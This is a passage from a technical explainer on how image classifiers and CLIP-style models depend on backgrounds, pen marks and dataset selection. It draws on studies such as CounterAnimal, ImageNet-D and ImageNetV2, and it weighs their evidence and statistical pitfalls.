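match = (sum of the overlaps of the paired boxes) / (the larger of the number of boxes before and the number after, not counting the pasted object)

An overlap of 1 means that two boxes coincide exactly. A position counted as affected if the match fell below 0.5:

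| Positions included | Share affected |
|---|---|
| All | 20.6% |
| Those where the pasted object covered at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% |
| Those where it covered no other object | 4.5% |

Most of the changes came from covering the original objects, which would trouble a person too. The 4.5% is more interesting because nothing in those pictures hid the original objects. It is also a cautious count. If one of four objects in a scene vanishes and the other three keep an overlap of 0.95, the match is 3 × 0.95 / 4 = 0.71, and the position does not count as affected. A stricter limit of 0.95 raises the share to 9%, but that includes small shifts of the boxes that hardly matter.

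In one example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when the researchers blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat. When they filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The detector's features for the cat evidently drew on the surroundings, both inside the box and beyond it. The researchers call this feature interference and suspect that it caused most of the failures they saw.

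Pasting may again have caused the mistakes, because it leaves abrupt edges that ordinary photographs don't have. An elephant is also very unlikely to appear in a living room. To avoid such unlikely combinations, the researchers copied objects within the same picture, and the detector still made strange mistakes, such as taking a cow's foot near a television for a remote control. But these copies also have pasted edges, and the researchers didn't test moved objects without them.

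The detector percentages do not apply directly to classifiers. Detectors have an extra step that removes overlapping boxes, so a change to one box can affect others. A whole-image classifier has no boxes and combines features from the entire frame, so interference should affect it at least as easily. However, its single answer changes only if the interference is strong enough to give another class the highest score.

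### Pen marks on photographs of moles

A tiny artefact can strongly affect a classifier if it was common in one class of training pictures. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) documents a case with a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network estimates from a magnified photograph how likely a mole is to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It had trained on more than 120,000 such pictures.

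The researchers photographed 130 moles, of which 23 were melanomas and 107 harmless. They photographed each one plain and then again with marks from a violet surgical pen on the skin. Finally, they cropped the marked pictures so that the marks lay outside the frame. These counts follow from the percentages that Winkler and colleagues report:

| Pictures | Melanomas found, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 | Harmless moles correctly classified |
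|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 84.1% |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 45.8% |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% |

The moles were the same in every row, so the pen marks must have caused the 41 additional false alarms. This is cleaner evidence than most background experiments provide, because someone drew the marks on the skin instead of editing the photographs in software.

The marks raised the network's melanoma scores but changed the order of the scores much less. A randomly chosen melanoma scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless mole with a probability of 0.969 in the unmarked pictures and 0.922 in the marked ones. A higher threshold for marked pictures could have prevented many of the false alarms, but a clinic that mixes marked and unmarked pictures would have no single threshold that suits both.

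The network produced fewer false alarms on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones, so removing the pen marks can't fully explain why cropping helped. The crop may also have removed other distracting skin, or made the mole larger in the network's input, as in the zoom experiments.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that marks appeared more often in the melanoma pictures used for training. This is plausible, because doctors tend to mark the moles they intend to cut out. Heat maps of the network's sensitivity also linked the marks to the false alarms. The test involved one device and only 23 melanomas, so it gives little evidence about how often other skin classifiers have this fault, or how many melanomas the marks might help them find.

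### When the background is good evidence

Classifiers can benefit from using the background. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use context, and that the background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted. In their uncontrolled count on ImageNet, the background corrected the network's answer on about 35% of the pictures and misled it on about 3%.

Probability theory gives a rule for combining the two kinds of evidence. If the dog's appearance and its background vary independently within each breed, then

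odds of whippet to greyhound = odds before seeing the picture × odds from the dog's appearance × odds from the background

In the earlier collection, 90% of whippets and 10% of greyhounds stand on grass, so a grass background favours "whippet" by 9 to 1. If blur makes the two breeds indistinguishable, a classifier that answers "whippet" on grass is right nine times in ten, whereas one that ignores the grass is right only half the time. In a sharp photograph of a whippet on a beach, the dog's appearance might favour "whippet" by 100 to 1, while the background favours "greyhound" by 9 to 1. Dividing 100 by 9 gives combined odds of about 11 to 1 for "whippet". A classifier that weighed the evidence correctly would therefore use the background in both photographs and answer "whippet" for both.

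When the background leads a network to misclassify a clearly visible object, the network is giving the object's appearance too little weight. Xiao and colleagues argue that this happens to networks more than to people, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures, but they did not test people on the pictures with exchanged backgrounds. Context also affects people. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people recognise objects in unlikely surroundings but take longer to do so.

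Even a network that weighs the background correctly for its training photographs can make mistakes when the odds change. In a seaside town, whippets and greyhounds may appear on sand equally often, so sand should not affect the classification, but a network trained on the old collection would still apply odds of 1 to 9. Classifiers of wild animals lose accuracy in the same way when the test photographs come from new locations.

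Pen marks raise a different problem, because they may be good evidence of melanoma. If doctors mostly mark the moles that worry them, marked moles are more likely to be melanomas, and a network that uses the marks could do well on pictures from the same clinic. But a doctor who consults the network wants to know about the mole itself. If the mark raises the melanoma score, the increase reflects only the doctor's own suspicion, which the doctor could mistake for a second opinion.

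## Whether vision-language models still depend on backgrounds

Most networks in the background experiments learned from photographs with one class label each, whereas CLIP learned from captioned pictures. There were good reasons to expect CLIP to depend less on backgrounds, because web pictures show whippets in far more places than ImageNet does, and a caption such as "our whippet at the beach" names the scene separately from the dog. The early results were encouraging too. In the zoom experiments, CLIP classified more than twice as many ObjectNet pictures correctly as a vision transformer with about the same accuracy on ImageNet.

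Training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes training CLIP on part of the LAION collection after removing the pictures closest to each test set. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-Sketch, by 11% of its previous value, and on ImageNet-R, by 6%.

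### How captions can teach the background

Captions are also correlated with backgrounds. If pictures captioned "polar bear" nearly always show snow, and few other pictures in a training batch do, CLIP can lower its loss by matching snow to the words "polar bear". It can learn this link even if no caption mentions snow.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, proved a version of this for a simplified CLIP with two classes. Each picture and its caption carry an object signal of strength 1 and a background signal of strength m. The two signals vary randomly, with spreads s and t, and the background matches the class in a share p of the training pairs. With a large training set and p close to 1, the error rate on pictures with the other class's background is at least

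1 − Φ(κ), with κ = (s² + 2 − 2mp) / √[(1 + s²)² s² + (2mp − 1)² t²]

where Φ(κ) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below κ. For example, if m = 2, s = 1 and t = 0.5, κ is about −0.4 and the model gets at least 66% of these pictures wrong. A similar formula gives an accuracy of at least 98% when the background matches. The proof assumes that the background signal is clearly stronger than the object signal (m must be at least 1.5 here). It shows that training on captions can't rule out dependence on backgrounds, but not how much a real CLIP model has.

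Wang and colleagues also tested whether naming the background in captions makes CLIP less dependent on it. They made pictures of nine classes, with 80% of each class's training pictures sharing a background colour. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these pictures with captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the colour. When the colours changed, neither kind of caption made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary training on labels did.

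### Animals in common and uncommon places

Wang and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset to measure how much vision-language models depend on backgrounds in real photographs. For each of many ImageNet animals, they collected 300 to 800 recent photographs from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones by hand, and labelled the background of the rest with terms such as snow, grass, water or sky. They then tested a small CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the common group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the uncommon group. The final dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs in the common groups and 5,926 in the uncommon ones.

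That CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% in the sky to 41.84% in trees, and for dung beetles from 56.92% on earth to 17.02% on a person's hand.

The table shows accuracy in per cent when models choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In names such as ViT-B/32, "B" indicates the size of the vision transformer (B is smaller than L), and "32" is the width in pixels of each square image patch.

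| Model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own pairs | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
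| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, strictly filtered | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

The 30-point gap in the first row is too large to be typical, because the researchers chose the groups based on that model's mistakes. Two other CLIP models of the same design, trained on different data, had gaps of about 24 points. Larger CLIP models had smaller gaps. Training on five times as much LAION data made little difference, but strict filtering of the data helped a great deal.

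Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to the links in this set. The two ViT-B/16 models support this, since the ImageNet model's gap is about half as large as CLIP's. But the researchers chose the groups using a CLIP model, which biases the comparison against CLIP. A set built from an ImageNet model's mistakes would probably favour CLIP, and the researchers themselves criticise older test sets for this. On the uncommon groups, the best CLIP models also score about 80%, compared with about 81% for the best ImageNet model.

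### What remains after the background is removed

Vultures in the sky have their wings spread, while vultures in trees are usually perched and may be partly hidden by branches. The two groups can therefore differ in pose and visibility as well as background, so a classifier that ignored backgrounds could still do worse on one of them.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the backgrounds. A segmentation program divided each photograph into objects. The researchers picked the animal, painted everything else grey, cropped the picture to a square around the animal and enlarged it. If the background caused the whole gap, CLIP should then have been equally accurate on both groups. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For two stronger models, a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and a ViT-H/14 trained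 on 5 billion filtered pairs, it stayed at about 10 and 6 points. (Wang and colleagues list 9.42 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on the same data, so the two groups may have used different versions or settings.)

The remaining gap could come from pose, lighting, age or any other difference between the animals themselves, but it can't come from the background pixels, which have been removed. The surroundings may still have some influence, because grass that hides a bear's feet changes the outline of the cut-out bear, and snow changes the light on its fur.

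The part of the gap that disappeared (6.5 points for OpenAI's model, a little under half) is harder to interpret because cropping and enlarging also make the animals more equal in size. If animals in the uncommon groups tended to be smaller, size explains some of that reduction. An unchanged gap also doesn't prove that the background had no effect. If an uncommon background lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points, and masking removes that effect but damages the pictures in that group enough to lower accuracy by the same amount, the gap stays the same.

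Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct label to choose the masks, but this made little difference to the gap. From all the objects the program found, they picked the one for which CLIP gave that label the highest probability. When they chose masks without the label, by how certain a group of five CLIP models was, the gap for OpenAI's model was 8.8 points instead of 8.5.

A result for Alpha-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a mask as an extra channel, is weaker evidence for their argument. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but the mask marks the region to focus on without removing the background, which can still affect the answer.

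A better-controlled test puts the same animals on both backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results for OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of bird cut-outs pasted onto photographs of land or water. CLIP's accuracy for waterbirds was 88.3% on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, it was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Pose can't explain these differences, so that CLIP model did depend on backgrounds. The ImageNet-9 experiments showed that pasting has its own faults, but they affect matching and conflicting backgrounds alike.

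### Which region leads to the wrong label

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked for the cause of each individual mistake. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance, groups a picture's patches into a few regions with similar features. It then blocks the network from using one region at a time and measures how much the picture's similarity to the predicted class name falls. If s is the original similarity and s_k the similarity without region k,

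importance of region k = (s − s_k) / (the sum of these differences over all regions)

A mistake counted as background-driven if the important regions overlapped more with the background than with the area inside the object's outline.

On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the pictures in the common group and 46.6% of those in the uncommon group. Background-driven mistakes made up 6.23% of the errors in the common group and 7.26% of those in the uncommon group, or 2.0% and 3.4% of each group's pictures. By this count, the background explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of the other mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

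This count is probably too low, because it doesn't measure what made the wrong label beat the right one. Suppose a dog on sand adds 0.20 to the picture's similarity to both "whippet" and "Italian greyhound", while the sand adds 0.01 to the first and 0.03 to the second. The sand decides the label, but the method would count this as a confusion between breeds, because 87% of the importance for "Italian greyhound" lies on the dog. When two animals look similar, a little evidence from the background can change the answer.

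Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, which varies one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 different scenes, which gave 33,000 pictures. Changes of size, viewpoint, position and orientation brought the total to 396,000. When only the background changed, the same CLIP model scored an average of 23.78 points lower than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

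They tested 18 versions of CLIP and its relative SigLIP. The last two columns of the table show each error rate multiplied by the share of mistakes that the method attributes to the background. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Accuracy, also resized | Background-driven mistakes, new backgrounds | Background-driven mistakes, also resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8 | 24.2 | 10.4 | 38.4 |
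| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7 | 27.2 | 6.3 | 22.2 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 62.2 | 32.6 | 5.9 | 20.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION | 61.6 | 33.5 | 6.8 | 21.7 |
| ViT-H/14, 5 billion filtered pairs, large input | 65.2 | 39.3 | 5.5 | 18.5 |

Changing the object's size lowered accuracy sharply, and in these five models it made mistakes caused by the background more than three times as common. This agrees with the experiments on pasted ImageNet objects, in which classifiers depended most on the usual surroundings when the objects were smallest. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy even further for 12 of the 18 models, but hardly raised the share of mistakes caused by the background.

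Part of the effect of object size may come from how importance is measured. When an object covers only a few patches, a slightly blurry map of importance spills over its outline and mostly covers background. The problem is worse for ViT-B/32, which divides its input into 64 patches, compared with 196 for ViT-B/16. Agarwal and colleagues recommend small patches to reduce dependence on the background, but small patches also make the map sharper.

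*From What to How* (2025) describes a search of CLIP's image network for components that contributed more to a class than expected. The researchers inspected these by hand and found more than 220 failures, caused by words with two meanings (a crane can be a bird or a machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text in the picture, or spurious visual links. CLIP resisted spurious links better than linear classifiers did, but was much worse with ambiguous words and text in pictures. The result on spurious links seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the test included 50 artefacts already known from one dataset. If the linear classifiers had trained on that dataset and CLIP had not, the test favoured CLIP, just as CounterAnimal put it at a disadvantage.

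### Whether generated scenes are a fair test

ImageNet-D goes further than COVAR by generating the whole picture with a diffusion model. Its background subset shows objects from 113 ImageNet classes in unlikely places, such as plates in a swimming pool. When Rubinstein and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on this subset, it classified only 17.6% of the images correctly. The same model scored 91.9% on the random backgrounds of ImageNet-9.

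Some objects in generated pictures may be drawn too badly for anyone to name with confidence. Masking partly tests this: with the background painted grey and the object enlarged, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 17.6% to 68.0%, or to 60.4% when the mask was chosen without using the correct label. Most of the objects were therefore drawn well enough for CLIP to recognise, and it had missed many of them because of the scene or their size in it. The remaining third could be poorly drawn, poorly masked or objects that CLIP really did get wrong.

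The 23.78-point loss in COVAR comes from comparing edited pictures with untouched photographs, so it includes the effect of any damage the editing model did to the object. In ImageNet-E, editing alone lowered accuracy by up to 2 points, and a different editing model could easily do more damage.

Generated scenes are a reasonable way to test whether a background can mislead a model, and they blend objects into their surroundings better than pasting does. But they don't reliably show how often backgrounds mislead models in ordinary photographs, because they include combinations that people rarely photograph, such as a plate in a swimming pool.

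### Subtracting the background from the representation

If the representation of a picture were simply the sum of an object part and a background part, a program could subtract the background without touching the picture. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested how nearly this is true. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures and compared each picture's representation with the sum of the two separate ones:

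additivity = cosine similarity of (representation of the whole) and (object alone + background alone)

A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Among models with the ViT-B/16 design, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 for a network trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2. CLIP and SigLIP give all pictures somewhat similar representations, which may partly explain their high values and makes the comparison between models less certain.

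Zaazou and Thomas pasted the same object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the representations, rather than subtracting anything directly. The object's part is the same every time, and the differences between backgrounds cancel out except for a variance that shrinks as 1/K for K backgrounds. They then retrained the image network to produce this average for the object on any background.

For the main test, they trained a linear classifier on top of the network with Waterbirds pictures in which 95% or 100% of the birds had matching backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. For CLIP, in per cent:

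| Image network | 95% matching | 100% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| Retrained on the same pasted pictures, with ordinary labels | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| Retrained towards the averages | 92.1 | 91.8 |

Much of the gain came from retraining on birds against random backgrounds (middle row). The averages added another 9 and 20 points. The method also helped on real photographs. On two similar birds from CounterAnimal, bramblings and bulbuls, it raised SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7% without any training on the task. Guessing between the two would give 50%. On cars and trucks, it raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 30 points, although the retraining included no trucks.

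The retrained network becomes worse at recognising scenes, a trade-off that Zaazou and Thomas accept. Their method also requires at least rough outlines of some objects, although outlines of 50 objects were nearly enough. It works only if the misleading feature is separate from the object. In the tests, the network chose between two classes, which is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

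A purely linear removal is simpler and needs no retraining. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, compared ways of finding a direction v of length 1 that stands for a concept, such as a watermark or a type of background, and removed it from the representation h:

new h = h − (v · h) v

For example, if "grass" is the direction (1, 0) and a picture's representation is (0.6, 0.8), removing "grass" leaves (0, 0.8). If being a whippet also contributed to the first number, that information is removed too.

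Zaigrajew and colleagues included CounterAnimal, but measured how well removal works only on pictures that exist both with and without the concept being removed. Removing a watermark that made SigLIP mistake cats for huskies recovered up to 96% of the lost accuracy. Removing frosted-glass blur recovered at most 19%, even though most methods could detect the blur almost perfectly. A program that can detect a nuisance factor in a representation therefore can't necessarily subtract its effect. Blur may be harder to subtract because it also destroys information about the object.

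The side effects of removing a direction depended on how the researchers had found it. With DINOv2 on photographs of faces, removing the difference between the average representations with and without a concept lowered accuracy by 15.3 points on pictures that didn't contain the concept. Removing a direction taken from a linear classifier lowered it by only 0.02 points.

### Multimodal assistants on the same photographs

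Assistants that reply in words often use an image network like CLIP's, so they may depend on backgrounds too. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal. To save computation, they had each assistant choose from only 20 class names, the ones that one CLIP model confused most with the right answer. MiniGPT-4 scored 47.99% on common backgrounds and 39.73% on uncommon ones, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.06% and 30.09%.

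These gaps of 8 and 10 points are smaller than the 15-point gap for OpenAI's CLIP model, ViT-L/14, but the assistants were also less accurate on common backgrounds. Relative to accuracy on those backgrounds, the drop was 17% for MiniGPT-4, 25% for LLaVA-1.5 and 18% for CLIP. The CLIP figures printed beside the assistants' results are also identical to those for 1,000 class names, so they can't show how CLIP would do with 20.

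On ImageNet-D's background subset, Rubinstein and colleagues quote an accuracy of 73.3% for LLaVA-1.5, compared with the 17.6% they measured for CLIP. This difference doesn't show that adding a language model overcomes a misleading background unless both models chose from the same list of answers. Both models are also much weaker than the assistants in the zoom tests, so their scores are weak evidence of how much current assistants depend on backgrounds.

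## How the collection of photographs builds in these weaknesses

Training photographs must vary enough in focus, object size and background for a network to learn that these don't determine the label. ImageNet's photographs went through several rounds of selection before training, and each round favoured pictures in which the object is easy to recognise. A blurred photograph of a whippet, for example, could be dropped in any of these rounds, even though nobody set out to exclude blurred photographs.

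### From the camera to the dataset

| Step | Probable effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People decide what to photograph and how | Objects sit near the centre, in their usual surroundings | Centring is measured, the photographers' habits are inferred |
| People decide what to upload | Blurred and badly exposed shots disappear | Inferred |
| A search engine matches pictures to a class name | Typical views with one obvious subject come first | Mostly inferred |
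| Annotators vote on each picture | Unclear pictures disappear | Measured for clarity in general, inferred for blur and size |

The evidence for the first two rows is indirect, because there is no record of the photographs people deleted. In the cropping experiments, the most useful region was at the centre in every test set. VGG-16 regained most of the accuracy it had lost to defocus once its training included blurred pictures, which suggests that the original set contained few of them. Photographers are only partly responsible for the link between whippets and grass, because whippets run on grass.

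Search engines then determine which uploaded pictures a collector finds. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that ImageNet's training pictures came from several engines, including Google, Yahoo and Flickr, while its validation pictures came almost entirely from Flickr. When Recht and colleagues collected new pictures from Flickr, they avoided sorting the results by "relevance" or "interestingness" because those orderings may rely on models trained on ImageNet, which would put the pictures that existing classifiers recognise at the top. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a similar precaution, building a new training set from the tags that Flickr users give their own pictures because Google's image search would have introduced significant bias.

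The search query also affects what the pictures show. To find pictures with several animals for ImageNet's object-detection task, Russakovsky and colleagues searched for scenes, with phrases such as "African safari", presumably because searching for "zebra" returned too few such pictures.

A search can also tie a class to an accidental setting. When Recht and colleagues sorted their results by upload date, they got many near-identical pictures from the 2012 Olympics for the gymnastics class "horizontal bar". At one stage, about half of their pictures of great white sharks showed museum models or statues. They removed the duplicates and some of the artificial sharks by hand, but a network trained on the raw results could have learned to associate sharks with museums.

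In the last step, annotators looked at a grid of candidate pictures for one class and selected those that contained the object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that their instructions were to ignore clutter and occlusion, so they could select a picture of a whippet even if it also showed a park bench. ImageNet kept only pictures with a "convincing majority" of votes, a threshold that varied by class. If a dog is so small or blurred that it could belong to several breeds, some annotators will probably not select it. The project also sought clear pictures, and *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) describes its goal as illustrating English nouns with high-resolution, carefully curated images.

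### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

To find out whether classifiers are as accurate on new photographs as on ImageNet's own, Recht and colleagues repeated the collection as closely as they could. They downloaded 208,145 candidate pictures from Flickr, most of them from the year after ImageNet's last collection period. At least ten online workers judged each picture, in grids of 48 with nearly the same instructions as before. The result for each picture was its selection frequency:

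selection frequency = (workers who selected the picture for its class) / (workers who saw it)

The researchers hid some of ImageNet's validation pictures in the grids to measure the selection frequency of those pictures too. For each class, they divided these pictures into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of a class's old pictures fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new ones did too. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones.

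Accuracy fell for all 67 models tested. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for five of them. The last column is for a second new set, drawn from the same candidates but limited to pictures that at least 70% of the workers selected.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | New pictures with frequency of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 58.8 | 68.0 |
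| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 75.3 |
| PNASNet, the most accurate | 82.9 | 72.2 | 80.2 |

Chance can't explain falls of 11 to 13 points, because with 10,000 pictures each accuracy is uncertain by about 1 point either way. Another suspect was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had compared models on the same validation pictures for years, so they might have picked designs that happened to suit those pictures. In that case the newest models should have lost the most. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less:

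accuracy on ImageNetV2 ≈ 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

Selection frequency had a much larger effect. Recht and colleagues also made a third set from the ten most frequently selected pictures of each class. Compared with ImageNet, average top-1 accuracy was 11.8 points lower on ImageNetV2, 3.2 points lower on the set with the 0.7 limit (average selection frequency 0.85) and 2.1 points higher on the third set (0.93). All three sets came from the same pool, and the researchers had checked the labels by hand. The choice of pictures therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, which is roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks newer than AlexNet, excluding a few designed to match AlexNet.

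These results don't show why rarely selected pictures are hard to classify. Recht and colleagues suggested object size, unusual poses or photographic filters, but did not test these explanations. Some of the difficulty may come from the class names. Workers often confused "nail", the metal fastener, with fingernails, which lowered the selection frequencies for that class regardless of the quality of the photographs.

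Obvious blur is an unlikely cause because the researchers removed it in a final review. They went through the whole set repeatedly and replaced pictures that were blurry, unclear, heavily edited or wrongly labeled, as well as drawings and pictures in which the target object was small or badly hidden. They did this partly to keep the new set close to ImageNet. Their written rule for choosing pictures is unusually direct evidence of the last kind of selection in the table of steps. The review raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points, though an unknown part of that gain came from correcting labels.

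### How noisy votes lowered the accuracy

The two sets had nearly the same measured selection frequency, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this did not control for the clarity of the pictures. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a picture, and because of this the new pictures were less clear than their measured frequencies suggested.

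Two piles of coins illustrate the problem. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and the second pile contains ordinary coins. Someone flips each ordinary coin ten times and keeps only those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. The kept coins match the first pile perfectly on the recorded flips, but they average five heads on the next ten.

Flickr's candidates resemble the second pile, because most were worse than the pictures that ImageNet had already selected. When a new picture and an old one both got eight votes out of ten, the new one was more likely to have been lucky. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, with n workers per picture,

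true frequencies in the new set = n/(n + a) × ImageNet's distribution + a/(n + a) × the candidate pool's distribution

where a is a constant that depends on the shape of the pool's distribution. In their illustration a is 4. Ten workers then produce a set whose true frequencies look like a mixture of 71% ImageNet pictures and 29% unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share drops to 9%.

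Engstrom and colleagues showed all of ImageNetV2 and part of ImageNet to new workers, 40 per picture. The average frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which had led by 2 points in the first study but now trailed by about 5. Both figures were higher than in the first study, probably because the new workers had to have a good record on earlier tasks. But the workers didn't know which set a picture came from, so this requirement can't easily explain the difference between the sets.

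The original votes contain the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14. In another test, they used half of the votes to choose pictures and the other half to check them. The votes used for choosing overstated the average frequency by 2 to 3 points.

To find out how much of the fall this explains, they asked how accurate a model would be on ImageNetV2 if its pictures were as clear as ImageNet's:

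adjusted accuracy = the sum, over all frequencies s, of (accuracy on new pictures with frequency s) × (share of ImageNet pictures with frequency s)

As an invented example, suppose a model classifies 80% of clear pictures and 40% of unclear ones correctly. If 60% of the new pictures are clear, its accuracy on them is 64%. If 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear, adjusting the new set to match that share raises the accuracy to 72%. The different mix of clear and unclear pictures therefore accounts for 8 points of any drop in accuracy between ImageNet and the new pictures.

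When the 40 votes were used without correction, the average fall shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those votes are noisy too, and two ways of correcting for the remaining noise gave falls of 4.6 and 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues prefer the 3.6-point estimate, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way. That estimate depends on an assumed family of curves for the true frequencies, although changing the number of adjustable parameters made little difference. They also expect differences between workers, which they did not model, to explain some of the remaining gap.

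The correction also weakens one of the original arguments against overfitting. It changes the estimated slope between old and new accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the better models may not have lost less accuracy than the others. This doesn't show that any overfitting took place.

The statistical artefact made the two sets seem equally clear, but the mistakes were real, because the networks did misclassify thousands of correctly labelled photographs. If about 8 of the 12 points of lost accuracy come from slightly less clear pictures, a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how strictly people have selected its test photographs. A test set as carefully chosen as ImageNet will therefore overstate accuracy on the unsorted photographs on an ordinary phone.

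### Photographs taken to order

Another approach is to control how people take the photographs. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects with prescribed backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. A participant might have to photograph a chair on its side or a teapot in the bathroom. If the instructions don't depend on the object, the background is of little use for predicting the label, and the photographer can't choose the most flattering angle.

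Accuracy falls by about 45 points for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 in the tests by Taesiri and colleagues, far more than on ImageNetV2. Backgrounds, rotations, viewpoints, cameras and photographers all changed together, so the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

The zoom experiments showed that framing explains part of the fall in accuracy. Cropping to the box around the object removes both the unusual background and the other objects in the room. A photograph of a teapot in somebody's home may also show a towel and a soap dispenser, so if only "teapot" counts as right, some apparent mistakes may be correct names for other objects.

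### Cameras that stay in one place

Pictures from wildlife cameras can tie a label to a background even more tightly than pictures taken by people. A camera fixed to a tree photographs whatever sets it off, always against the same rocks and branches. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested classifiers on pictures from such cameras, and the classifiers made more mistakes at new locations than at locations in their training data.

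A network can use the place where a picture was taken as a shortcut, just as it could use grass to tell whippets from greyhounds. If researchers split the pictures at random into training and test sets, the same places appear in both, so the shortcut also works on the test. Pictures from a camera at a new location would reveal the shortcut, because the network could not rely on familiar rocks.

Pictures from these cameras also aren't selected for clarity. A picture enters the collection even if the animal is tiny, half out of the frame or blurred by its own movement. If blur and small animals are equally common at familiar and new locations, they can't alone explain a fall in accuracy at the new ones. Comparing familiar and new locations therefore isolates the effect of place better than comparing wildlife pictures with ImageNet would.

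### Which differences go with mistakes

ImageNet still contains some variation. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) recorded it for all 50,000 validation pictures. Trained annotators compared each picture with the three pictures of its class that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest probability. They ticked any of 16 factors that made the picture different, such as background, pose, a smaller object, darker light, a partial view or the presence of other objects. The list does not include blur.

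In the pictures that remained after selection, the object was noticeably smaller than in the prototypes in 2,866 (6%), the light was darker in 515 (1%), and the background differed in 35,467 (71%). In a random sample of about 12,000 training pictures, the object was smaller in about 10%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe the two sets as similar overall, but they differ somewhat in how often the object is smaller, perhaps because the training pictures came from more search engines.

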